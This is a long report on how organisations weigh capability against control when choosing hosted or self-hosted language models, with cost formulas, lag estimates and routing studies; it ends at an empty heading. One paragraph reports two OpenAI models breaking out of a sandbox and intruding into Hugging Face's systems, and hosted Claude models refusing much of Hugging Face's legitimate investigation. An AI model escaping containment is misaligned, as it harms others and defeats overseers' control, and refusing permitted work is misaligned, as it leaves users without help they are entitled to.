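# Capability versus control: how organisations choose which AI models to deploy

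## Where a model runs and who controls it

An organisation that wants to use a large language model, a program trained on text that can write, summarise and answer questions, must decide whose computers to run it on. The strongest models are hosted models, which run on computers belonging to their makers or to a cloud company and which customers use over a network. Other models come as files that anyone may download. They are usually weaker, but an organisation that runs one on its own computers can decide where its data goes, whether the model stays available, which version runs and what staff may use it for. Controllability is the degree to which the organisation, rather than a supplier or a government, makes these decisions. In exchange for control, the organisation gives up some capability. The capability gap is the difference in performance, on the organisation's own tasks, between the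 best hosted model and the best model it can control.

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' discharge letters can send them to the strongest hosted model, or keep them and settle for a model its own servers can run. At Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, regulation ruled out sending patient data to outside services. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Raisaro and colleagues, 2026) tested six small downloadable models there on a server with three graphics processors. The better ones could find a planted fact in a long letter almost every time, but they did badly at summarising 40 letters, where the best model scored 0.169 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score counts word sequences shared with a reference text, so a good paraphrase can score low. But clinicians who judged the models' diagnoses and notes for patients were also mostly between dissatisfied and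 neutral. The hospital did not run a hosted model for comparison.

University Hospital Bonn in Germany made the same decision but used more hardware. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a single server with eight graphics processors running DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists rated its translations of reports a median of 9.5 out of 10 and its draft conclusions a median of 6. The hospital now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees. According to the trade magazine 24x7, Boston Children's Hospital is beginning to adopt a hosted product, OpenAI for Healthcare, and is keeping its internal tool while it evaluates the move.

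### Weights, inference and tokens

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Once trained, the model is essentially a very large file of these numbers. Inference means running the model on a computer to calculate a response to a prompt. Suppliers measure and price this work in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its GPT-5 model. At about four tokens to three words, summarising a 3,000-word discharge letter in 300 words would have cost just under one cent, excluding any text the model generated while reasoning.

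Text has to be sent to the machine that holds a model's weights before the model can process it. In an ordinary service, whoever operates that machine can log the text, replace the weights with a newer set or switch the model off. Control therefore depends mostly on who operates the machine and who else has a copy of the weights.

### Five ways to deploy a model

The simplest arrangement is to use a model through its maker's public interface, either a chat application or an API, which lets the customer's own software send requests. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a guide that an outside expert wrote for the European Data Protection Board, explains that the customer's text passes through this interface to the provider's machines, where the model produces an answer, and that the provider may log both the text and the answer. The customer relies on a contract with the provider for protection.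 OpenAI keeps such logs for up to 30 days by default to watch for abuse, and customers need its prior approval to have their content left out of them.

Large cloud companies also offer hosted models through the customer's existing cloud account. In Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, AWS copies the model maker's software into separate accounts that it operates itself, not into the customer's account. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the maker has no access to those accounts and therefore can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers. The customer still relies on an outside company to protect its data, but that company is AWS instead of the maker, which may be a real gain if the customer already trusts AWS with its records.

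The maker of a model still sets conditions when the model runs on another company's cloud. Anthropic says its policies "follow the model". AWS's *Data retention* describes a zero data retention setting, under which AWS keeps nothing after answering. Customers who choose it cannot use Anthropic's strong models Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 without a special exemption. Anthropic requires that prompts and answers for these models be open to human review, so AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and may read them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such condition. Customers therefore control retention, but may have to give up the best model if they want none of their data kept.

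Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a customer can use a host that had no part in making it. Nagle and Yue call such hosts third-party inference providers and give Groq and Together AI as examples. These providers compete on speed and price because they can all serve the same model. The customer still sends its text to an outside company, but that company has no monopoly on the model.

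Self-hosting means running the model on machines that the organisation owns or controls. The Bonn hospital keeps its server in its own data centre. Nowak and colleagues point out that a software flaw, a wrong setting or a tampered component can leak data from a local machine too, so they put the model on an internal network with no route to the outside. They also added firewall rules on the host machine and wrote automatic tests that try to reach public addresses and should fail. The system shuts itself down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The hospital's data protection officer capped the storage of chats at 30 days. This is also OpenAI's default, but in Bonn the hospital holds the chats and sets the limit. The information security officer required a live audit, and the works council agreed on condition that nobody used the usage statistics to monitor employees.

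An air-gapped installation has no connection to outside networks. Bonn's installation is not air-gapped, since staff reach it over the hospital intranet. An air gap prevents leaks and remote attacks over the network, but someone has to carry every update in by hand, and the model cannot search the web or call an outside service.

### Four kinds of control

These arrangements divide control into four kinds, though buyers often speak of it as one thing. Control over data covers who can read, keep or pass on what the organisation sends. Control over continued access means the buyer can keep using the model whatever its supplier or a government decides. Control over version and behaviour covers which weights run, when they change and whether the organisation may adapt them. Control over permitted uses covers the tasks that the law, a licence, a contract or the model's own refusals rule out. Under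 standard terms, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Data | Continued access | Version and behaviour | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's public interface | Weak: the maker receives the text | Weak: the maker can withdraw the model | Weak: the maker decides on changes and retirement | Weak: the maker's rules and refusals apply |
| Hosted model in the customer's cloud account | Partial: shut off from the maker, open to the cloud company | Weak: depends on both companies | Weak: both companies decide what stays on offer | Weak: the maker's rules and refusals apply |
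| Open-weight model served by a third party | Weak: the host receives the text | Fairly strong: other hosts can serve the same weights | Partial: the customer can choose a version while the host offers it | Partial: the licence and the host's terms apply |
| Self-hosting | Strong, if the organisation secures the system | Strong | Strong | Fairly strong: the licence and the law still apply |
| Air-gapped installation | Strongest | Strong | Strong | Fairly strong: the licence and the law still apply |

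The options are listed in order of increasing overall control, but control in the data column does not increase at every step. For example, a hospital that moves from a model in its cloud account to an open-weight model run by an unfamiliar host gains a more secure supply but may well lose control over its data.

Open weights help most with continued access, because nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) stresses this as a danger, since a harmful model cannot be withdrawn, but for a customer who depends on a model it guarantees continued access. That guarantee saves the customer more than the trouble of signing a new contract, because staff learn how one family of models behaves and build their tests and instructions around it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and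 colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as a source of lock-in, because what a team has learned about one model carries over only partly to another. A customer who keeps the weights can change hosts without losing that know-how.

Control over the model version matters most where an organisation has to show that a tool still works as it did when tested. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) concerns software that extracts specified facts from radiology reports. After extra training on that one task, a small local model matched a leading hosted one. Its weights then stay frozen, which protects the hospital from unannounced changes in behaviour and from a vendor retiring the model. But a self-hosting organisation has to notice flaws and install fixes itself, whereas the operator of a hosted model can correct a flaw for every customer at once.

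A case from July 2026 shows why permitted uses belong on the list. Two OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to hold them, and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public library of open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first turned to two hosted Claude models to investigate. Although Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose and could pay, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then did the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version compressed by Nvidia.

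Models with open weights can still carry restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licence conditions. Unlike a refusal, a licence creates a legal duty, and the model will run whether or not the user complies.

### Open weights and self-hosting

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, and a self-hosted model is one the customer runs on its own machines. The terms often appear together because a customer usually needs downloadable weights to self-host, but open-weight models are also often run on someone else's machines. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, publishes the weights of its Qwen models and, as Xu and colleagues note, also charges customers for running them in its cloud. One hospital could use Qwen through Alibaba, another through an American host, and a third on its own server. All three would have the same model,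 but only the third would keep its patients' letters on site.

Buyers may prefer open-weight models run by an outside host. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) hypothesises that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than self-hosting, because an outside host spares them the work of running graphics processors. If that is right, a rise in open-weight use is weak evidence that organisations are gaining control over their data, and some of the rise may reflect price.

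"Open source" is a narrower term still. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so an outsider can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. A hospital that only wants to keep its letters in-house needs just the weights and the software to run them, but one that needs to know whether a model learned from other people's medical records would also want the training data and code.

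### Containing the data and containing the model

Containment means keeping a model, the data it receives and the actions it can take inside boundaries that the organisation sets and can enforce. An organisation can easily contain the data without containing the actions. Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent, a system that uses tools and carries out tasks with little human oversight, on an air-gapped server and lets it edit patient records. Patient data stays in the building, but the agent can still overwrite a list of medicines. If the hospital instead uses a hosted chatbot without tools, it sends patient data to an outside provider, but the chatbot can only return text for a doctor to read.

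Besides using network barriers, the Bonn hospital limited the system to supporting radiologists with text and excluded autonomous clinical decisions. The barriers held throughout the pilot but did not affect the quality of the answers. Of the 16 radiologists who had the model draft conclusions from findings, three reported at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm a patient if left uncorrected.

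The reasons hospitals give for running models locally are mostly about data. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot et al.) describes an assistant that runs entirely inside the hospital's network to protect patients' privacy. Buyers often want to contain their data without limiting an agent's actions. Keeping data inside costs money and may reduce capability, but the tool can still do its work. Every limit on an agent's actions removes part of the job the organisation acquired it to do. Hugging Face, for example, looked for a model that would refuse less.

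Privacy and outside oversight can conflict. AWS stores prompts to the Fable models because Anthropic wants someone to be able to spot misuse, which means customers give up some privacy. An organisation that hosts its own model keeps its prompts private but loses that outside check. Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, and that the use of these models is harder to monitor. Any limit on what a self-hosted model does therefore has to come from the organisation running it.

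## How to calculate when a weaker model is worth more

An organisation choosing between a hosted model and a contained one, which it runs inside boundaries it can enforce, can express the whole comparison in dollars a year. For a single task, such as summarising discharge letters, the formula is:

Net value = V × q − E − D − K

V is the task's yearly value if the model did it perfectly, and q is the share of the work the model does well. E is the expected loss from data exposure, which is the yearly chance of a serious leak multiplied by its cost. D is the expected loss from interruption, whether a supplier withdraws the model or the organisation's own server fails. K is the running cost, including the wages of the people who maintain the system and check its work.

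The contained model is worth more when V times the capability gap is smaller than the sum of its savings on E, D and K. A saving can be negative, since the contained model may well cost more to run. Where the law forbids sending the data to an outside host, the calculation is unnecessary because the hosted model is unavailable whatever the value of q.

In an invented example, a task consists of a million pieces of work a year, each worth $10 when done well, so V is $10 million. The hosted model does 90% of them well and the contained model 80%, so choosing the contained model gives up $1 million a year. In return, the yearly chance of a serious leak falls from 2% to 0.5%. Interruptions cost $0.15 million less, but running costs are $0.2 million higher.

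If a leak would cost $30 million, the expected loss from exposure is $0.60 million with the hosted model and $0.15 million with the contained one, a saving of $0.45 million. Adding the other saving of $0.15 million and subtracting the extra cost of $0.2 million leaves a net saving of $0.40 million. That is less than the $1.0 million of lost quality, so the contained model is worth less. If a leak would cost $100 million, the saving on exposure is $1.5 million and the net saving is $1.45 million, so the contained model is worth more. The two models break even when a leak would cost $70 million, because 1.5% of that is $1.05 million, which equals the lost quality plus the $0.05 million of net extra cost.

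A company that handles public documents and a hospital that handles psychiatric notes could test the same two models, get the same scores and rightly choose different models.

### What moves the threshold

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Leak cost at which the models break even |
|---|---|
| None | $70m |
| Each failure also does $10 of damage | $137m |
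| The capability gap halves, to 5 points | $37m |
| 80% quality serves as well as 90% | $3.3m |
| The hosted model's yearly leak chance is 4% | $30m |
| The contained model's yearly leak chance is 1.5% | $210m |

The basic formula assumes that a failed piece of work earns nothing but does no harm. When failures do harm, as they often do, the capability gap costs more than the lost output. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) accounts for this by setting a price on each mistake and subtracting it, along with the costs of running the model and waiting for it. For medical diagnosis, the paper estimates that about one error in 1,500 leads to a malpractice suit and that a suit costs $500,000 on average. That works out at $333 per error, although the paper also gives the figure as about $1,000. Either number is probably too low for a hospital that cares about its patients,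 since it includes only the payouts.

Zellinger and Thomson also tested whether it is better to try a cheap model first and send a question to the strong model only when the cheap model's confidence is low. On hard mathematics problems, ignoring waiting time, sending everything straight to the strong model was usually better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a pairing whose first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was unusually good at detecting its own errors. They conclude that anyone automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than computing. That is good advice about q and K, but their experiments put no price on leaks or interruptions, which are the terms that can justify a weaker model.

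Some tasks are not worth automating below a minimum quality. Suppose that each failure in the example costs $30 to put right and that checking each piece of work costs $4. The hosted model then earns an average of $2 per piece (90% of $10, minus 10% of $30, minus $4), while the contained model loses $2. The minimum success rate is 85%, which leaves a choice between the hosted model and no model. The hosted model brings in $2 million a year before its other costs. A 2% chance of a $100 million leak has an expected cost of $2 million, which would cancel that gain, and the organisation should leave the work to people.

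The cost of checking a model's output is easy to forget because it does not appear on the supplier's bill. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, make this point about models that search software for security flaws. They divide the total cost, including the hours people spend confirming and reviewing reports, by the number of genuine flaws rather than the number of reports. A model that produces many false alarms can therefore be expensive per flaw even when each report is cheap.

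The leak probabilities are the least certain numbers in the formula. At 2% a year, an organisation would expect one serious leak in fifty years, so it can learn very little about the probability from its own history. The last two rows of the table show how much a bad estimate matters. Uncertainty alone does not favour either model, because a chance equally likely to be 1% or 3% gives the same expected loss as 2%. But an organisation that could not survive a $100 million loss should give that loss more weight than the formula does. The probabilities may also change after the choice, if staff put more sensitive material into a system because they believe it is safe.

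Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation with different values, and they report that the best choice often stays the same across a wide range. In the example with a $100 million leak, the contained model remains the better choice as long as the two yearly chances of a leak differ by more than 1.05 percentage points. Whether the gap is that large is easier to judge than either chance on its own.

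### Choosing task by task

Most organisations will have tasks on both sides of the threshold. Suppose one has two tasks like the one above, and a leak from the first would cost $30 million and a leak from the second $100 million. Its best choice is routing, which here means using the hosted model for the first task and the contained model for the second. Using the hosted model for both would lose $0.45 million a year on the second task, and using the contained model for both would lose $0.60 million a year on the first.

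Choosing the best model for each task can't produce a lower total than using one model for everything, unless running two systems adds costs. It often does, because a server costs about the same whether it handles one task or both. In this example, routing is worthwhile only if the second system adds less than $0.45 million to costs.

Tests of routing support a simple version of this calculation. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models 294 questions covering seven types of task in three languages. The best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. A fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of task type and language answered 262 correctly for $3.33. Task type mattered far more than language. Of the 29 questions that the best single model missed and another model got right, choosing by task type alone recovered 21, and adding language recovered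 only 2 more. Lee chose the table using the same questions he scored it on, which inflates its score. He also ran everything twice and found that 5.37% of the individual results changed under the same settings, so the accuracy gain may be partly noise. The cost saving is less likely to be noise, since the total bill changed by only 3.8% between the two runs.

Software that picks a model for each question, called a router, adds less than one might expect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routers on 21 datasets. No model was best at everything, yet several routers, including a commercial one, did not reliably beat the best single model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes average scores from the part of that benchmark that used small models. The best single model scored 68.0, the best router 71.9 and the best model for each dataset 73.1, while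 a perfect choice for every question would have scored 91.6. The single model, the per-dataset models and the perfect choices were all picked with hindsight. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) suggests that routers fall short because they have to predict which model will succeed before seeing any of them attempt the question. Routers learn that one model is good at code and another at mathematics, but an organisation can record that in a table without a router.

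These gains depend on different models being good at different things, but a contained model may be worse at everything. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, who used a hosted Claude model for four weeks and then a self-hosted GLM model for another four. The share of code changes that repaired earlier mistakes was 45.9% with Claude and 74.9% with GLM, and it was higher with GLM at every level of difficulty. The coding tool changed along with the model, so the difference is not due to the models alone.

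Peng and colleagues then calculated what routing would have done with all 613 changes. Their costs include the developer's time spent on repairs.

| Policy | Total cost | Share of changes that were repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the hosted model | $11,419 | 49.1% |
| Hard and medium work hosted, the rest local | $9,890 | 57.9% |
| Only hard work hosted | $8,412 | 64.6% |
| Everything local | $7,388 | 73.4% |

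Each step towards the local model saved money and led to more repairs. Routing can still be right in such a case, but only if using the local model reduces exposure, interruptions or running costs more for some tasks than for others.

How much work could move to a weaker model depends on how much of it is easy. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested small, locally run models on a million single-turn questions and found that, as a group, they could handle 88.7% of them. In the paper's simulation, sending each question to a small local model where one sufficed, and to a large cloud model otherwise, cut energy, computing and cost by 60–80%. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time achieved about 80% of those savings. Single questions are easier than the long chains of work in the Pegatron case, which helps explain why the two studies support different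 conclusions.

For an organisation that wants control, the sensitivity of the data should matter at least as much as the difficulty of the task. According to *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026), existing routers select models based on performance and cost but not sensitivity. *PRISM* (2025) describes the alternative, in which a small local model handles private prompts and a cloud model handles harmless ones. But if only sensitive prompts stay local, anyone who can see where a prompt went learns that it was sensitive. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) cites work in which an observer could identify the model from encrypted traffic alone. Keeping all personnel work local, whatever each prompt contains, reveals less than deciding prompt by prompt.

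### What the contract leaves open

The size of D in the formula depends on what the supplier is free to do. Economists have studied the same problem since Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms make some things themselves and buy others. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) starts from the fact that every complex contract is incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything. When something unforeseen happens, the two sides have to adapt. If the assets involved are generic, a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere, so a simple contract is enough. If the assets are specific, meaning that they lose much of their value outside the relationship, buyer and seller depend on each other, and the case for bringing the work in-house is stronger.

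A chatbot that staff use to draft emails is close to generic. An insurer's claims system, with two years of instructions and tests tuned to one model's behaviour, is specific. Williamson's argument implies renting the model for the chatbot and seriously considering owning the one for the claims system.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from residual rights of control, which cover everything the contract leaves out and belong to whoever owns the asset. In their example, a publisher has paid a printer for a certain number of copies and then discovers that it could sell more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

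*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow it. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. Economists call this hold-up.

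The customer of a hosted model is in the same position as the plant. A contract can fix the price and level of service for a year or so, but it can hardly specify how the next version will word a refusal or interpret an ambiguous form, and it may not specify how long the current version will remain available. The supplier decides these things because it owns the weights and the machines. Data terms work the same way, as Anthropic's storage rule for its Fable models shows.

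*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership more narrowly, as the power to exclude others from an asset. A firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only drop the whole firm as a supplier. Similarly, a hospital that dislikes its host's new storage rule can replace the host and keep the model only if the model is open-weight.

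They illustrate the consequences with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to share the gain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He would get 80, which is less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef gets 120, so he learns. Similarly, a company that expects its supplier to raise prices once the company is committed may never build the system that would have made the model really useful. This may be the worst damage from dependence, and it may be invisible. It lowers V × q in the formula even if no interruption ever happens.

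In Hart's example, the power plant can protect itself by buying the mine, or by building at an equal distance from several mines and paying more for transport. A company takes the second option when it writes software that works with several suppliers' models. Self-hosting is more like buying the mine. But buying the mine weakens its manager's incentive to improve it, because the new owner can veto her ideas or take part of the gain, whereas a customer who downloads weights gets only a copy and the developer keeps full control of its own research.

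But a copy gives the customer no claim on the next version. Xu and colleagues point out that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Customers kept the Llama models they already had, but those who had counted on free successors faced a growing capability gap. Hart adds that owning the mine is worth little if its manager is irreplaceable, because she can demand a huge salary. A company has the same problem if only one engineer understands its AI server.

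### The value of being able to switch

A customer who can leave cheaply is much less exposed to hold-up, and can also benefit if the models themselves change. In the case with a $30 million leak, the hosted model is worth $0.60 million a year more than the contained one. Suppose there is an even chance that the capability gap will shrink from 10 points to 2 within a year. The contained model would then be worth $0.2 million a year less in quality but save $0.40 million, so switching to it would gain $0.2 million a year. Since there is only an even chance of this, the ability to switch is worth $0.1 million a year, or $0.5 million over the following five years before discounting. An organisation could reasonably spend up to that amount now on instructions, tests and data formats that work with more than one model, even though the hosted model is clearly the right choice today.

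How easily a customer can leave also affects what the supplier charges. In Xu and colleagues' mathematical model, a supplier whose customers learn a lot about its particular AI model sets a low price at first, then recovers the discount from later revenue once they are locked in. The supplier finds it harder to keep customers who can apply their experience to a rival's model. A low price may therefore be a reason to check how much of the work would still be usable after switching suppliers.

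Self-hosting can reduce flexibility too. Someone who rents computing by the hour can stop, but someone who has bought a server has already spent most of the money. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that buying hardware pays for itself within a few months for small models but takes about five years for large ones. Few organisations can say which model they will want in five years. If the gap might widen or narrow, that is a reason to rent first and buy later, unless a leak in the meantime would be very expensive.

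### Whether managers calculate this way

Managers may use a rule of thumb instead of making this calculation. A hospital board might forbid patient data from leaving the building, and a start-up might use whatever model its engineers already know. Williamson's theory allows for such rules because it does not require managers to calculate well. He adopts the economist Herbert Simon's description of people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so", and adds that they can look ahead to some extent.

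Rules like this can give the same answer as the formula in most of the cases they cover. Keeping patient data inside the hospital is right whenever a leak would be expensive enough, but the rule fails in marginal cases, such as when the hospital extends it to staff newsletters. The break-even figure is also easier for a manager to use than the full formula, because the manager only has to judge whether a leak would cost well above or well below $70 million.

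A harder problem is that the person who chooses the model does not bear the organisation's losses. A head of security takes the blame for a leak but gets little credit when a thousand colleagues receive slightly better answers, so he may choose containment even when the formula doesn't justify it. A sales director with a quarterly target may favour capability instead. In the 1960s, Williamson himself modelled managers who pursue their own aims. He later judged that such work had produced few predictions and little testing.

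If organisations behave roughly as the formula implies, they will contain models most often where leaks are expensive and the capability gap is small, and they will move work back to hosted models when the gap widens. If habit or fear of blame drives the choice instead, a change in the gap should make little difference to what they buy.

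## How far controllable models lag and what they cost to run

On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the strongest hosted model on sale was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis built to track models over time. Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a hosted model at Kimi's level, had been available for 93 days, so by this measure Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

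Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it has fallen another day behind every day since. An organisation that installed it in December and kept it for a year would end up with a model 15 months behind. The lag for open-weight models as a group shrinks only when someone releases a better one. In June 2026, Doubleword extended the trend on one index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and projected that the lag would reach zero on about the day of Raschka's measurement. It warned that a single benchmark does not give a complete picture.

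Other evaluators get longer lags. For each day from January to late May 2026, the research group Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled sets of scores. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*.

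### The gap in points

Between January and May, the gap on Epoch's index averaged 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the following April. Points are harder to interpret than months because they depend on which tests the index includes.

Artificial Analysis showed how much the choice of tests matters when it revised its main index in October. On 23 October, Kimi scored 55 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a new mix of tests, and Kimi dropped to 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. It has since widened because Anthropic released a better model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65, about 19 points above Kimi (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

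Tests with secret questions or answers carry 60% of the weight in the new index. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by training on text that contains the answers, and Epoch suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. This difference probably explains part of Kimi's fall, but perhaps not all of it, since Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests and gave more weight to scientific work.

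### Short tasks and long agent work

On some short, well-defined tasks there is no gap. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, beat the best models then on sale from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see) when Moonshot introduced it in July, according to tests by the evaluator Arena cited in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Kimi K3 broke 90%!* (2026) reports that K3 also scored above 90% on a writing software company's own test of spotting and correcting errors in long English texts, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on both quality and price.

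The same model did much worse on a long job. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so a paying customer would have met refusals from those models that Kimi did not give.

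The gap in completed attacks was much wider than the gap in steps, which is likely in any long job because small differences in error rates compound. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and neither can recover from a mistake, the first will complete a 50-step job 61% of the time and the second 36%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, which narrows the difference if the weaker model is equally good at repairs and widens it if not.

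It is less clear that the lag in months is longer for agent work. The evaluator METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success falls to 50%. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a trend to METR's data and found a lag of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch's general figure. At that lag, closed models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours. That is generous, because a model at its 50% limit fails half the time, and few organisations would give it a day's work without checking the result.

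Lags are also longer in some subjects. For cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier* (2026) reports that the UK institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in August. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a very different task from a 20-hour network attack. An organisation should therefore consider the subject of its tasks as well as their length.

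### Why an organisation's own gap may be different

The new Artificial Analysis index gives a quarter of its weight to science, including physics reasoning that a hospital doesn't need for summarising discharge letters. It also tests models at their highest effort settings, where Fable 5.2 averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. Few organisations would pay that for routine work, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's published scores all came from maximum effort and probably overstate its practical performance.

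For routine work, the realistic hosted alternative may be a cheaper model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 and lists its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot's list price for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same, but Kimi scores about 11 points lower.

Even if controllable models never close the gap with the leading models, the gap can stop mattering for a fixed task. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on the tests that were current in each period. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5 on the tests used when it was the standard, and by December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1. The leading laboratories had by then moved on to harder problems, but a company whose work resembled the older tests had little reason to follow them, because it could get nearly the same results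 from a model whose weights it could keep. Index designers remove tests that most models pass, so an index tends to show a gap even when the models do equally well on many organisations' tasks.

The only way to find out is to run both models on a large sample of past work. Suppose an organisation tries each model on a separate set of 200 pieces of work and measures success rates of 90% and 80%. The true gap could easily be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. In the earlier example, where the two models broke even at a leak cost of $70 million, that range puts the threshold anywhere between $23 million and $117 million. With 1,000 pieces each, the range narrows to about 7 to 13 points. Giving both models the same pieces usually narrows it further, because neither gets an easier batch.

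### Small models with extra training

An organisation can also close the gap on one task by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the task with correct answers. The small local model that matched a leading hosted one at extracting facts from radiology reports had been fine-tuned.

Extraction suits a small model well because the answer is short and already in the text, so the model needs little outside knowledge. Much of what it has to learn is local convention, such as which phrases this hospital's radiologists use for a doubtful finding and which category the records department wants for it. A stronger general model has not been trained on those conventions, so it has to guess them or get them from its instructions. A few thousand training examples may teach them better than a page of instructions.

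Fine-tuning helps much less when the hard part is the reasoning. A small model trained on finished legal opinions may learn to imitate their form and still get the law wrong. Long agent tasks are harder still to fine-tune for, because the examples have to cover what to do after something goes wrong, and most organisations record results rather than every step. If the work changes, for example because the hospital adopts a new report template, the fine-tuned model may also do worse than the general one until somebody prepares new examples.

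In a fair comparison, the hosted model gets the same help as the small one. If the small model has been trained on 2,000 examples and the hosted model gets only a one-line instruction, the result mostly measures the value of the examples. The organisation should put some of the examples in the hosted model's instructions, or fine-tune it too where the supplier allows this, and then test both models on documents written after the examples were collected.

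The main expense is usually the training examples. A specialist who spends five minutes on each needs 167 hours to produce 2,000. Running the model afterwards is cheap, because a model with 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary graphics card. If the organisation later switches models, it can reuse the examples to train or test the new one.

### The hardware for Kimi K3

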